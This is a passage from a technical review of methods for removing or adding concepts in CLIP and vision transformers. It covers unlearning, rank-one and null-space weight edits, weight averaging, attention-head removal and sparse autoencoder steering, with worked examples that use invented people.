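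The goal is to break an association instead of erasing a word. In one example, Stable Diffusion no longer draws the fruit for "apple" but still draws Apple's products. A projection along the word "apple" couldn't separate the fruit from the products. The same ability would matter for removing only one of two people who share a name.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 86.08% to 0, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 72.85% to 90.99%. The rise means that the model adapted to CIFAR-100 while it was forgetting. Training and test pictures came from the same collection, so the test wouldn't reveal lower accuracy on other kinds of image. Oddly, most of the rise came from the consistency loss, which is meant to keep the model as it was. Without that loss, accuracy on the other classes was 73.14%.

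A simpler baseline called gradient difference, which raises the error on the forget set while preserving performance on the retain set, came within about a point, at 0 and 89.96%. CLIPErase did better on Conceptual 12M, a larger collection of captioned web images, where it left 0.74% accuracy on the forget set against the baseline's 4.96%. (The text of the paper gives 0.3% for CLIPErase on this test, which doesn't match its own table.)

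On Flickr30K, a set of photographs with full-sentence captions, removing a concept also worsened retrieval for pairs without that concept. The forget set was every pair that contained the chosen concept, about 1% of the data. For these pairs, the share of captions that retrieved the right photograph as the top result fell from 28.61% to 3.37%. For the retained pairs, it fell from 22.76% to 17.71%, a relative drop of more than a fifth.

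### Forgetting part of a class

Sometimes the images to be forgotten share a caption with images that CLIP should still match to it. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making CLIP forget Disney's Mickey Mouse but keep versions drawn by the public. In one of the paper's experiments, CLIP has to stop matching pictures of marmosets to the caption "monkey" but keep matching pictures of three other kinds of monkey to it. Moving the text vector for "monkey" or projecting it away would affect all four kinds, so the edit has to change how the image encoder separates marmosets from the rest.

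The method first ranks the image encoder's layers. For each layer, it estimates how sensitive the image-caption similarity is to the layer's weights on the forget set, and divides this by the sensitivity on the retain set. A high ratio means the layer matters more for marmosets than for other monkeys. This ranking is a form of locating, similar to SLUG's two scores. The method then adds small trainable matrices to the selected layers and trains them to lower the similarity between marmoset images and the text "monkey".

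This also damages the other monkeys, so a second stage trains the model on the retain set, which is small and may not resemble CLIP's original training data. Zhang and colleagues couldn't use that data, so they adjust the retained images slightly until the statistics inside the network match averages that CLIP stored during its original training. Convolutional versions of CLIP store these averages in batch normalisation layers. Vision transformers, which most of the locating work has studied, don't have those layers, so this step would need a substitute.

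The last stage averages the edited weights with the original ones:

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta^{\text{edited}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta^{\text{original}}.$$

The method picks the $\alpha$ that gives the best accuracy on a small calibration set. The concept stayed forgotten in practice, although this rule doesn't ensure it, since $\alpha=0$ would restore the old model. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smaller of two convolutional CLIP models. ObjectNet is a set of images of everyday objects in unusual positions and places.

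| Method | Marmosets | Other monkeys | All of ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 54.7 | 59.8 | 68.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.9 | 32.2 | 22.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the other monkeys | 2.5 | 87.1 | 25.6 | 19.6 |
| All three stages | 0.0 | 50.2 | 54.5 | 45.2 |

Gradient ascent removed marmosets, but also nearly every other monkey. The three stages lowered accuracy on the other monkeys by only 4.5 points. They did more damage far from the target, on ObjectNet, where the model lost about a third of its accuracy. SLUG, in contrast, did little damage on ImageNet and more on other faces. The difference probably comes from the retain sets, which contained other monkeys here and a general sample of web images for SLUG.

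Another experiment removed airplanes using only the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on those airplanes fell from 81.3% to 7.6%, but on ImageNet's sharper photographs of airplanes it fell only from 53.6% to 49.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to forget only one subgroup, but the edit would be too narrow for someone who wants to remove the whole concept. Fine-tuning can make forgetting depend on how the images in the forget set look, so an edit trained on a studio's publicity portraits of Keller might leave CLIP able to recognise her in snapshots.

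### Splitting an image into named concepts

A photograph in the forget set also contains things that CLIP should go on recognising, such as the grass under a turtle. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, try to separate them before training. They have ChatGPT list the concepts in the forget-set images, embed each concept with CLIP's text encoder, and collect the vectors as the columns of a matrix $C$. They subtract the average image from the image vectors and the average concept from the concept vectors, because the two kinds occupy different regions of the space. Then they look for a short recipe for each image vector $\mathbf z$:

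$$\mathbf w^*=\arg\min_{\mathbf w\ge0}\lVert C\mathbf w-\mathbf z\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf w\rVert_1.$$

The last term favours recipes with few ingredients. A photograph's recipe might be 0.6 "turtle", 0.3 "grass" and 0.1 "stone". ICED sets the weights of "turtle" and its synonyms to zero, which leaves a vector made of "grass" and "stone". One loss trains the image encoder to output that vector for the photograph. A second loss preserves the match between images and captions in the retain set. A third is meant to separate the target concept from the rest of the image, but its printed formula uses the full recipe, so it doesn't single out the target.

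The ablation on CIFAR-10's airplane class fits this reading. The separating loss alone lowered accuracy from 54.10% to 0% on airplanes, but also from 66.61% to 40.53% on the other classes. Adding an airplane-free target, like the turtle-free one, raised accuracy on the other classes to 55.92%. With all three losses, accuracy was 74.61% on the other classes and 1.20% on airplanes. ImageNet accuracy fell from 53.81% to 52.04%.

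Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on the side effects. Suppose the target concepts have a total weight of 0.6 in an image, and each has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the target's caption and at most 0.1 to an unrelated caption. Deleting them lowers the target's score by at least $0.6\times0.8=0.48$ and changes the unrelated score by at most $0.6\times0.1=0.06$. The bound applies to the recipe with the target deleted, not to the network that training produces. It is also weakest where it matters most, for captions naming people similar to the target. Such captions can be close to the target concepts, so the limit on the change in their scores may not be small.

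### Whether locating is worth it

All these methods can bring recognition of a target close to zero, at least on their developers' own tests, and CLIPErase and ICED do so without ranking layers. Removal therefore doesn't depend on finding the right place first, which agrees with SLUG's result for random layers. Any benefit of locating the concept lies in limiting the damage and the computation. SLUG needs only one step in one matrix, whereas CLIPErase trains both encoders at length and still loses some accuracy on unrelated searches. But ICED's retention losses kept ImageNet accuracy within two points without choosing layers, so a good training objective can apparently limit some of the damage too.

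The published figures are not enough to rank these methods against single-layer edits. SLUG's main results are for people in vision transformers. The Lipschitz, subgroup and ICED results above are for objects and animals in convolutional models, and CLIPErase used other datasets. None of the four lists SLUG as a baseline. Different groups also report incompatible results for the same method on the same task. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that two other groups got when they ran Kravets and Namboodiri's Lipschitz method on the same type of convolutional CLIP.

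| Target | Tested by | Target before | Target after | ImageNet before | ImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box turtle | Zhang and colleagues | 64.5 | 1.9 | 59.8 | 31.9 |
| Box turtle | Lin and colleagues | 68.0 | 37.0 | 51.9 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10 airplane | Zhang and colleagues | 81.3 | 1.1 | 59.8 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 airplane | Lin and colleagues | 54.1 | 67.8 | 53.8 | 53.9 |

One group found that the method removes the target but severely damages the model, while the other found that it leaves the model intact but removes little or nothing. Their starting accuracies also differ, so the groups probably used different weights, captions or test images, and they must have used different settings for the method.

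ICED's reported lead over the subgroup method has another problem. Lin and colleagues report that, for box turtles, the subgroup method kept 91.78% of the original accuracy on other turtles, 91.14% on ImageNet and 65.62% on ObjectNet. Zhang and colleagues had published 98.7%, 84.6% and 62.6% for box turtles, and 91.7%, 91.1% and 65.6% for marmosets. The box turtle table seems to use the marmoset ratios, multiplied by new starting accuracies. If so, it doesn't compare the two methods.

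SLUG compared single gradient steps that used the same objective, data and model and differed only in which weights they could change. No one has yet run the same experiment for the longer training that these methods use.

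## Adding or correcting recognition by editing weights

To remove a person, an edit only has to push the similarity between their photographs and their name below some rival's. Adding a person is harder, because the similarity has to rise above every rival's, including for photographs that nobody used in the edit. Take an invented newcomer, Nadia Brandt, who doesn't appear in CLIP's training data. For each photograph $x$ of her and every other name $n$, the edited model needs

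$$\cos(\mathbf v(x),\mathbf t_{\text{Brandt}})>\cos(\mathbf v(x),\mathbf t_n),$$

whatever her age, the lighting or the angle. Photographs of other people must also stay closer to their own names than to hers. Otherwise an edit could pull every face towards "Nadia Brandt" and count as a success.

### What the name has to supply

CLIP's text encoder turns any string into a vector, even a name that is absent from its training data, because it can break unfamiliar words into fragments. But nothing in training tied that vector to a face, and it may lie very close to the vectors for similar names. If two text vectors have length 1 and a similarity of $c$, an image's lead for one name over the other is

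$$\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf t_a-\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf t_b=\mathbf v\cdot(\mathbf t_a-\mathbf t_b),\qquad\lVert\mathbf t_a-\mathbf t_b\rVert=\sqrt{2-2c}.$$

When $c$ is 0.7, the difference between the text vectors has length 0.77, and the image vector has to shift by at least 0.065 to raise the lead by 0.05. When $c$ is 0.95, the length is 0.32 and the shift has to be at least 0.16. Moving the photographs' vectors about 2.4 times as far is more likely to disturb their other similarities.

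CLIP can also confuse ordinary words. In *EvdCLIP*, Meng, He and colleagues (2025) give an example in which it distinguishes a beach from a camp of tents but confuses the camp with a village, even with dictionary definitions. They used a language model to describe how things look and added the descriptions to the search captions. Among fine-tuned models, the right photograph then ranked first for 52.0% of Flickr30K captions, up from 49.2%. The method leaves out names such as "New York", which are hard to describe visually in a few words. People's names raise the same difficulty, since "a woman with short grey hair" fits many women.

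A photograph can supply information that an entity's name lacks. *WikiCLIP* (2026) keeps CLIP's image encoder frozen and trains a separate entity encoder, which combines encyclopedia text about an entity with patch features from a photograph of it. This depends on the frozen image encoder already placing different photographs of the entity close together, so it would make sense to check that before editing any weights. If Brandt's photographs have an average similarity of 0.80 to one another and never more than 0.65 to anyone else's, a better vector for her name may be enough. If they are as close to her sister's photographs as to one another, the image encoder has to change.

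It is safer to raise the similarity between Brandt's photographs and her name slightly above that of the closest competing text than to maximize it. Images and captions occupy different regions of the shared space, so a good match may have a similarity of only about 0.3. Moving the photographs all the way onto the vector for her name would give a similarity of 1, but would also take them far from other photographs and probably from captions such as "a woman in a red coat".

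### Borrowing the representation of something familiar

The target for an edit can be a representation that already leads to the right answer. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with convolutional networks. Suppose a classifier recognises cars with ordinary wheels but fails on cars with wooden ones. The edit makes one layer respond to a wooden wheel as it would to an ordinary wheel, and the rest of the network processes that response as usual.

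The method needs a pair of images that differ only in the wheel, and a mask that marks where the wheel is. The keys $k^*_{ij}$ are the vectors entering the chosen layer at the masked locations of the image with the wooden wheel. The values $v^*_{ij}$ are the vectors leaving that layer at the same locations of the original image. Santurkar and colleagues then solve

$$\min_{\Lambda}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad W'=W+\Lambda(C^{-1}d)^{\mathsf T}.$$

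$S$ is the set of masked locations, $f$ is the layer, $d$ is the main direction the keys share, and $C$ summarises the keys of other concepts. ROME, which appeared a year later, uses an update with the same rank-one form. Unlike in ROME, $f$ can include a nonlinear function, so the method finds $\Lambda$ by optimisation instead of a direct formula.

In one test, they taught a classifier to treat snowy roads as roads, using a single ImageNet picture of a police van in which they replaced the road with snow. The edited model made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, whereas fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help. On 246 ImageNet pictures that contain snow, such as those of skis, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer pictures classified correctly.

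In their other test, Santurkar and colleagues edited the image encoder of a convolutional version of CLIP. The word "iPod" on a piece of paper can make CLIP label a teapot as an iPod, so they mapped the written word to the representation of a blank area. This edit, made with one example image, corrected every error in their small test set. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of the errors, but only with certain settings. It sometimes made CLIP link the word to the object in the training image, or made it worse at recognising real iPods.

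Adding a face is different because no existing face leads to the new name. Mapping Brandt's face to Maria Costa's would make CLIP label her Maria Costa. An edit could instead try to give Brandt's face the same representation as an image of the words "Nadia Brandt", which may already lie close to the text vector for her name because CLIP can recognize words in pictures. This reverses the iPod edit, but it is speculative. CLIP might represent her photographs as photographs of text, and a face varies far more between pictures than a printed word does. The alternative is to find the new value by gradient descent, as ROME does.

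### Averaging the old and new weights

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, added recognition to CLIP without first locating any concept in the model. Their method, PAINT, fine-tunes CLIP on a task it does badly, then averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, as Zhang and colleagues' method for forgetting marmosets does in its last stage. They choose $\alpha$, the fine-tuned weights' share of the average, by testing different mixtures on images from both the new task and an old one. The text encoder's vector for each class name stays fixed, so the image encoder has to learn to match it. PAINT therefore relies on the class names already having usable vectors.

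A rough calculation suggests why a mixture can be better than either model alone. If the original weights are close to the best ones for the old tasks, a small change raises the loss on those tasks roughly in proportion to $\alpha^2$, while the benefit on the new task grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the model would get about half the fine-tuned model's benefit on the new task, with about a quarter of its added loss on the old tasks. Real networks only approximate this, and fine-tuning may move the weights too far for it to hold.

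In a large CLIP model, PAINT raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points on nine separate tasks, including handwritten digits, satellite images, traffic signs and car models. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point each time. Recognizing car models is the closest of these tasks to recognizing named entities, because CLIP has to match a particular design with its name. But each edit added a whole task using many labelled images, and fine-tuning took 2,000 steps of 128 images each, or 256,000 image presentations. The results are therefore little evidence of whether PAINT could add one person from a handful of photographs.

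The method can also add several tasks to one model. Fine-tuning on all nine together brought average accuracy within 0.5 points of using a separate model for each task. As with edits to language models, adding the tasks one after another worked less well than adding them together, especially in a smaller CLIP model. Ordinary fine-tuning in sequence left that model's average accuracy over old and new tasks 4.6 points below where it started, while mixing the weights after each task left it 11 points above.

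PAINT can also change recognition of things that were not part of the edit. When Ilharco and colleagues patched CLIP on half of the classes in a satellite-image collection, accuracy on the other half rose by 7.3 points. That helps when the goal is to improve a whole skill, but it is a risk when the goal is to add only Brandt. A change to the whole encoder can spread to related images, and the effect could as easily have been harmful.

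### Learning which hidden units to change

Changing only part of the network might limit such spread. Yang and colleagues trained a second network to choose the part. It takes an image that the classifier got wrong and outputs a mask marking the hidden units in certain MLP layers whose weights the edit may change. Ordinary gradient descent then changes those weights until the classifier labels the image correctly.

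To narrow the search, they first fine-tuned either the MLPs or the attention modules in three neighbouring layers of a 12-layer vision transformer at a time, using the 100 volleyball photographs. Fine-tuning the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance of generality and locality. They chose these layers based on the results of the edits and did not use causal tracing to estimate where the information was stored.

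To train the mask network without collecting thousands of real mistakes, the researchers pasted a patch from one picture over part of another. The network learned to select weights whose adjustment would restore the classifier's original prediction, with a penalty for large masks. After about nine hours of training on one GPU, the mask network could handle real mistakes it had not seen.

The tests used 2,354 photographs and 1,952 computer-generated images, divided into 18 groups with similar errors. Most editing methods almost always corrected the image used for the edit. On other images with the same error, they either did less well or succeeded only by disturbing predictions elsewhere. To test locality, Yang and colleagues used 2,071 images that the original model classified with low confidence, because side effects are easier to detect on these than on a random sample. Of the methods they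 compared, their masks gave the best balance between correcting similar errors and preserving other predictions.

Part of that success comes from changing fewer weights. Random masks of the same size did about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty that keeps most weights unchanged. The choice of individual units mattered mainly for very small edits, since random masks fell clearly behind the learned masks only when the edit could change less than 1.65% of the model's weights, or about one hidden unit in ten in the three chosen layers. The learned masks seemed to depend on the kind of error, since they overlapped much more for images in the same group than for images in different groups.

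ROME generalised poorly in these tests, but the comparison is not enough to tell whether rank-one edits suit image encoders. Yang and colleagues applied ROME to the last MLP layer, even though their own search had found layers 8 to 10 better for fine-tuning. ROME was also designed to use the last token of a subject's name, which has no equivalent in an image. A fairer test would try a rank-one edit at every layer and with more than one choice of token.

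### Attention heads or MLP layers

In *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) argue that earlier work copied its focus on MLP layers from language models, and that attention influences a vision transformer's predictions more than those layers do. Their method finds the attention heads most responsible for a wrong prediction and removes the features those heads contribute. It then learns a matrix that adjusts the image representation to protect predictions on unrelated images. They report better generality and locality than existing methods. Long-Kai Huang, one of the three authors, also worked on the study that chose MLP layers 8 to 10.

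The two papers measured different things, which is why their results appear to contradict each other. Yang and colleagues asked which weights they could fine-tune with the fewest side effects, and found that fine-tuning attention layers harmed locality. Huang and colleagues asked which parts influence the prediction most. A part's strong influence on the prediction can make it risky to edit. SLUG's results on CLIP fit this pattern, since choosing a layer by importance alone did more damage than choosing one at random.

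The form of the edit also matters. Fine-tuning three whole attention layers changes every head in them, while removing selected features leaves the other heads alone. Yang and colleagues also applied LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices, to attention in every layer. It preserved locality but generalised badly. This result supports the distinction because it shows that editing attention doesn't always harm locality, even in the experiments that favoured MLP layers.

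Their search for the best layers also used only one kind of mistake in one ImageNet classifier, and other layers could be better for another kind. In CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues found that late attention layers contribute most of what determines the label, which fits Huang and colleagues' view. But that measurement left out anything the MLP layers contribute through attention, so it doesn't rule out editing the MLP layers.

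*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) shows that removing a head can correct an error. When a vision transformer misclassified a picture of an overskirt, a garment worn over another skirt, switching off head 9 in layer 11 sharply raised the probability of the right label. In another picture, the same head supported the label "sunglass" and head 10 supported "jersey". A head that contributes to an error in one picture may provide useful evidence in another, so an edit that permanently disables it needs testing on many images.

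Other work also suggests that a few heads can control a concept. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) switches off heads in CLIP that carry misleading cues, such as background or gender, and strengthens useful features from other heads. It reports a gain of more than 50% over other methods that need no training on the worst-performing group of images. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) found that editing as few as 1% of heads could suppress or enhance chosen concepts. They studied models that generate text, including some that accept images, so their result is less direct evidence about CLIP.

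Suppressing a head can correct an error only if the rest of the model supports the right answer strongly enough. In this invented example, CLIP should recognise Brandt but scores Maria Costa higher, and one head responds to the red coat that Costa often wears.

| | Nadia Brandt | Maria Costa |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity before | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Contribution of the head | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Similarity without the head | 0.24 | 0.22 |

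Removing the head puts Brandt first because other parts of the network already connect her face with her name. (The example ignores the change in the length of the image vector, which affects both names equally.) If nothing in the network made that connection, no removal would create it, and the edit would have to add it to an MLP layer, an attention head or the final projection. Head removal is therefore better suited to correcting recognition than to adding it.

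Settling the dispute for CLIP would require editing MLP and attention layers with the same target, photographs and kind of update, and searching equally hard for the best layer of each type. The papers differ in too many of these respects for their scores to settle it.

### Tracing and null-space editing in one method

*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies causal tracing and AlphaEdit's null-space projection to vision transformers that classify medical images. Given images that a classifier gets wrong, the method looks for influential MLP layers, computes a change to their weights, and restricts the change to directions that the classifier doesn't use for a sample of correctly classified images.

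The tracing uses the same three runs as for language models, adding noise to the patch tokens and restoring the output of one MLP layer at a time. A layer's score is how much of the correct label's probability returns when its output is restored. X-Edit repeats the process with 32 samples of noise and edits the three layers with the highest scores, so the edited layers can differ between images.

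Tracing can be used on an image that the model gets wrong, because the clean run can still give the correct label more probability than the noisy run does. Restoring the clean activations then shows which layers support the correct label, but a different layer could be responsible for the mistake.

Next, X-Edit takes 500 training images that the model classifies correctly, which it calls anchors. It stacks the chosen MLP layer's input vectors for their CLS tokens as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. From $K_0$ it computes a projection matrix $P$ as AlphaEdit does, with the same eigenvalue threshold of 0.01. A weight change of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves the layer's output for the anchors' CLS tokens almost the same.

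Five steps of gradient descent find an output vector for each wrongly classified image that moves the model towards the right label. If $K_1$ holds the inputs for those images and $V_1$ holds the new outputs, the method minimises

$$\lVert(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta PK_p\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2.$$

The first term corrects the errors, the second protects the images used in earlier edits (their inputs are in $K_p$), and the third keeps the change small. The solution has the same closed form as AlphaEdit's update.

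The edit depends on the anchors only through $K_0K_0^{\mathsf T}$, which an operator can calculate in advance. A hospital could therefore edit the model later without keeping the anchor images. The edits took 0.18 to 1.31 seconds per image.

### Six medical tasks

Liu and colleagues tested X-Edit on four public collections of medical images and two ways of dividing stages of liver fibrosis. They took the errors to correct from one set of images and measured accuracy on another. In the table, changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and "learned masks" is Yang and colleagues' method. Fine-tuning corrected all the errors in every task.

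| Task | Test images | Errors fixed, X-Edit | Accuracy change, X-Edit | Accuracy change, fine-tuning | Errors fixed, learned masks | Accuracy change, learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 14 of 14 | −0.36 | −0.94 | 12 of 14 | −3.27 |
| Skin | 2,005 | 92 of 93 | −1.00 | −4.04 | 77 of 93 | −28.38 |
| Organs | 17,778 | 3 of 3 | +0.23 | −0.03 | 3 of 3 | +0.06 |
| Retinas | 400 | 38 of 38 | −0.50 | −3.50 | 27 of 38 | −9.25 |
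| Liver, stages 1–3 or 4 | 141 | 11 of 11 | −5.68 | −29.79 | 6 of 11 | −33.33 |
| Liver, stage 1 or 2–4 | 141 | 8 of 8 | −4.25 | −56.74 | 1 of 8 | 0.00 |

X-Edit fixed 166 of the 167 errors and did less damage than fine-tuning in every task, but its losses on the liver tasks are still substantial. With 141 test images, the 5.68-point loss in the first task means that an edit correcting 11 images left eight more test images wrong than before. The 4.25-point loss is a net loss of six images. The exact size of the loss is uncertain with so few images, but these results hardly support the claim that null-space editing avoids forgetting.

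Retraining on all the data, including the errors, is evidently unreliable with as little data as the liver tasks have. In the first task, it lost 11.35 points, twice as much as X-Edit. In the second, it lost only 1.42 points but corrected only four of the eight errors. Liu and colleagues treat retraining as the best achievable result, so these tasks don't show how close X-Edit comes to an ideal edit.

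The comparison with learned masks may also be unfair. Yang and colleagues designed their method to correct one image at a time. They also tried it with two or three images that shared the same kind of error, but left larger batches for later work. In this comparison, it had to correct up to 93 errors in one model, and it has nothing equivalent to X-Edit's term for protecting previous edits. Liu and colleagues mention Huang and colleagues' attention-head method but did not test it, so their results don't help settle the dispute about where to edit.

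Liu and colleagues do not show that choosing layers by causal tracing helped. They varied the number of edited layers, optimisation steps and anchors. Editing more layers or taking more steps fixed more errors but did more damage, while adding anchors reduced the damage. They report no comparison with editing three random layers, or the same three layers for every image. This comparison would be important because Hase and colleagues found that, in language models, tracing was a poor guide to where edits succeed.

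For anyone who wants to add a person, a larger gap is that the results do not directly measure whether an edit generalises to new images. The "errors fixed" column counts the same images that X-Edit used to compute its update. In the general test set, losses on other images could cancel out an improvement on images with similar errors. Correcting CLIP's errors on the photographs used in the edit would be of little use to Brandt unless CLIP also recognised her in new ones.

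### What the null space protects

X-Edit's stated aim is to keep the model's output the same for every anchor image. The projection protects only the edited layer's output for the anchors' CLS tokens. This protection is approximate because the threshold lets through directions that the anchors use slightly.

The patch tokens have no such protection. An MLP layer applies the same weights to every token, so a patch with input $x_j$ has its output changed by

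$$\Delta P\,x_j.$$

The edit leaves a patch's output unchanged only if the patch's input stays within the protected directions. In the two-dimensional example used for AlphaEdit, the layer had stored the key $(1,0)$, and the edit added $(0,2)$ to the second row of the matrix. Suppose the CLS input of an anchor image is $(1,0)$, so its CLS output stays the same. If a patch in the same image has the input $(0.5,0.3)$, the second number in its output changes by $2\times0.3=0.6$. An attention head in the next layer that gives this patch a weight of 0.4 takes in a change of $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, applies its own matrix, and passes the result to the CLS token. The model's prediction can therefore change even for an image in the protected set.

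The exception is the last MLP layer, since no later attention layer can carry changes from the patches to the CLS token. But X-Edit changes three layers for each error. If it edits layers 6 and 9, the edit in layer 6 changes the patches, and attention in layers 7 to 9 can carry those changes into the CLS token. When the CLS token reaches the MLP in layer 9, it may no longer match the vector in $K_0$. Recomputing the anchors' inputs after each edit would help, but would require keeping the images.

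For an image outside the anchor set, the protection depends on how closely its CLS input resembles those of the anchors. That input is the sum $k=k_{\parallel}+k_{\perp}$, where $k_{\parallel}$ lies in the protected directions and $k_{\perp}$ in the free ones. The edit changes the output by $\Delta k_{\perp}$. More anchors usually leave less of a new image's input in the free directions, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that a larger anchor set reduces the damage.

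More anchors also leave less room for edits. Five hundred vectors can cover at most 500 directions, so a matrix with 3,072 inputs, a common size inside an MLP layer, would have at least 2,572 directions free. If the anchors covered every direction, editing would be impossible. In a face edit, the choice of anchors would matter as much as their number. Photographs of landscapes would do little to protect Brandt's sister, but many photographs of her might protect the directions that the edit needs to recognise Brandt.

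The approach does suit CLIP in one way, because it preserves a layer's whole output vector for each protected input, not just the top label. CLIP's users can compare an image with any caption, so an edit has to preserve far more than one label. Including patch tokens among the anchors would extend the protection to systems such as LLaVA, which take those tokens directly as input.

### Changing the final projections

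Other closed-form edits improve CLIP as a whole. In *TowerBridge*, Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) edit the two matrices that project image and text representations into the shared space. They look for directions in which wrong but high-scoring pairs agree more than correct pairs do. They then shrink a quarter of the directions by 10% in both matrices, so each of these directions contributes 81% (0.9 × 0.9) as much as before to the dot product between an image and a caption. Finally, they make a smaller second adjustment.

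The method needs 25,000 matching pairs but no gradient training. On COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, it improved retrieval in all 21 CLIP models tested. The sum of six retrieval percentages rose by 16.8 points on average, or 2.8 points each. ImageNet accuracy never fell by more than half a point. However, the edit applies to every image and caption and adds no new entity.

Alomari and colleagues found that the directions that favoured wrong matches also carried useful information, since removing the strongest of them made retrieval worse in every model, while mild shrinking improved it. An edit meant to separate Brandt from a look-alike might also work better if it weakens what they share instead of deleting it. The researchers also let an agent based on the language model GPT-6 Astra edit any part of either encoder, and 12 of its 13 final edits changed a projection matrix.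 This isn't strong evidence that projections are the best place to add a person, because the researchers had given the agent a measure of agreement between the two encoders, and their goal was general retrieval.

### No rank-one edit of a named person

No published study appears to have used a rank-one edit to insert or remove a named person or character in CLIP's image encoder. The closest is the iPod edit by Santurkar and colleagues, which changed how a convolutional CLIP encoder responded to one written name but was meant to leave recognition of the object itself unchanged.

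The other results are indirect evidence. The learned masks, Huang and colleagues' method and X-Edit all correct classifiers, and X-Edit works with a short, fixed list of medical labels. PAINT adds recognition to CLIP itself, but it changes the whole encoder and uses many labelled images. None of these methods had to distinguish one person from thousands of others, including lookalikes, while keeping the embedding useful for any caption.

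A researcher could attempt the experiment with existing methods. They would collect photographs of Brandt from different years and angles, find a target vector by gradient descent, and compute a closed-form update that preserves both the CLS and patch tokens of other faces. They would need to try several layers and several kinds of token, since there is no reliable way to choose either in advance. They could then test the edited model on photographs not used in the edit, to see whether CLIP had learned her face or only the pictures used in the edit.

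Correcting a wrong name would need a further check, because the model might still associate the image with the old person. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) tests for this in models that answer questions about images. After an edit that changes whom the model identifies in a photograph, it asks for another fact about that person, such as an actor's best-known role, and offers one answer for the old identity and one for the new. If the model still chooses the old answer, it still links the image to the old person. For CLIP, one could compare the photograph with captions that describe each person's work without naming them. If Brandt's photograph now matches her name but still matches descriptions of Costa's films better than descriptions of her own, the edit has changed the name without fully replacing the old identity.

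## Removing and adding concepts by changing activations

An operator can also change CLIP's activations while it processes an image, without changing its weights. For example, they can switch off the attention heads that respond to written words. Most recent work of this kind targets a single direction in the residual stream, which is finer than a whole head, and often uses a sparse autoencoder to find it.

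### Rewriting an activation as a list of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It takes the activation $v$ of one token at one layer, rewrites it as a long list of features $z$ that are mostly zero, and then tries to rebuild $v$ from the list. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, give the simplest version as

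$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\mathsf T}(v-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat v=b+\sum_k z_k n_k.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $b$ is a learned offset, and $n_k$ is the direction that feature $k$ adds to the activation. Training minimises

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $K$ largest features. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent. Researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, usually from the images that activate it most.

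To suppress a feature, one sets $z_k$ to zero, and to raise it, one sets $z_k$ to a larger number $z_k'$. The edited activation should then be

$$v'=v+(z_k'-z_k)\,n_k,$$

which changes $v$ along one direction only. It is tempting to decode the edited list instead and pass the result on. But the reconstruction is never perfect, and decoding the list also throws away the error $\varepsilon=v-\hat v$, whatever the image shows. In this invented example, the autoencoder has a "glasses" feature along $(1,0)$ and a "face" feature along $(0,1)$, and the edit suppresses "glasses".

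| Photograph | Activation | Features found | Decoded without the error | Error kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face with glasses | (5, 3) | glasses 4, face 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Face without glasses | (1, 3) | face 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |

Decoding without the reconstruction error changes the second photograph's activations, even though it has nothing to suppress. The loss can be large. In one of Pach and colleagues' tests on CLIP's last layer, the reconstruction captured 66.8% of the variation in the activations. In *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026), using another autoencoder's reconstructions without editing any features lowered CLIP's average accuracy by 0.9 points on one group of tests and 1.6 on another.

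Keeping the error can make removal incomplete. If the autoencoder captures only part of what identifies Anna Keller, the rest is in $\varepsilon$, which the edit doesn't change.

### How many features steer the output

A feature that responds to dragons doesn't necessarily make CLIP report a dragon when someone raises it. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured this for a 12-layer CLIP model. Their autoencoders turn each activation of 768 numbers into 49,152 features. They set one feature to a high value in every patch, let CLIP choose among 5,000 words, and compared the probabilities $\tilde P$ with the original ones $P$. A feature's steerability is the squared change, averaged over images and summed over words:

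$$S_f=\sum_w\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\bigl(\tilde P_i(w)-P_i(w)\bigr)^2.$$

If steering moves all the probability onto $n$ words in equal shares, and those words' probabilities started near zero, the score is about $n\times(1/n)^2=1/n$. Joseph and colleagues count a feature as steerable if its score is above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten words. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested (11%) were steerable, and steering with about 100 of these put practically all the probability on a single word. Across the deeper layers, typically 10–15% of features were steerable.

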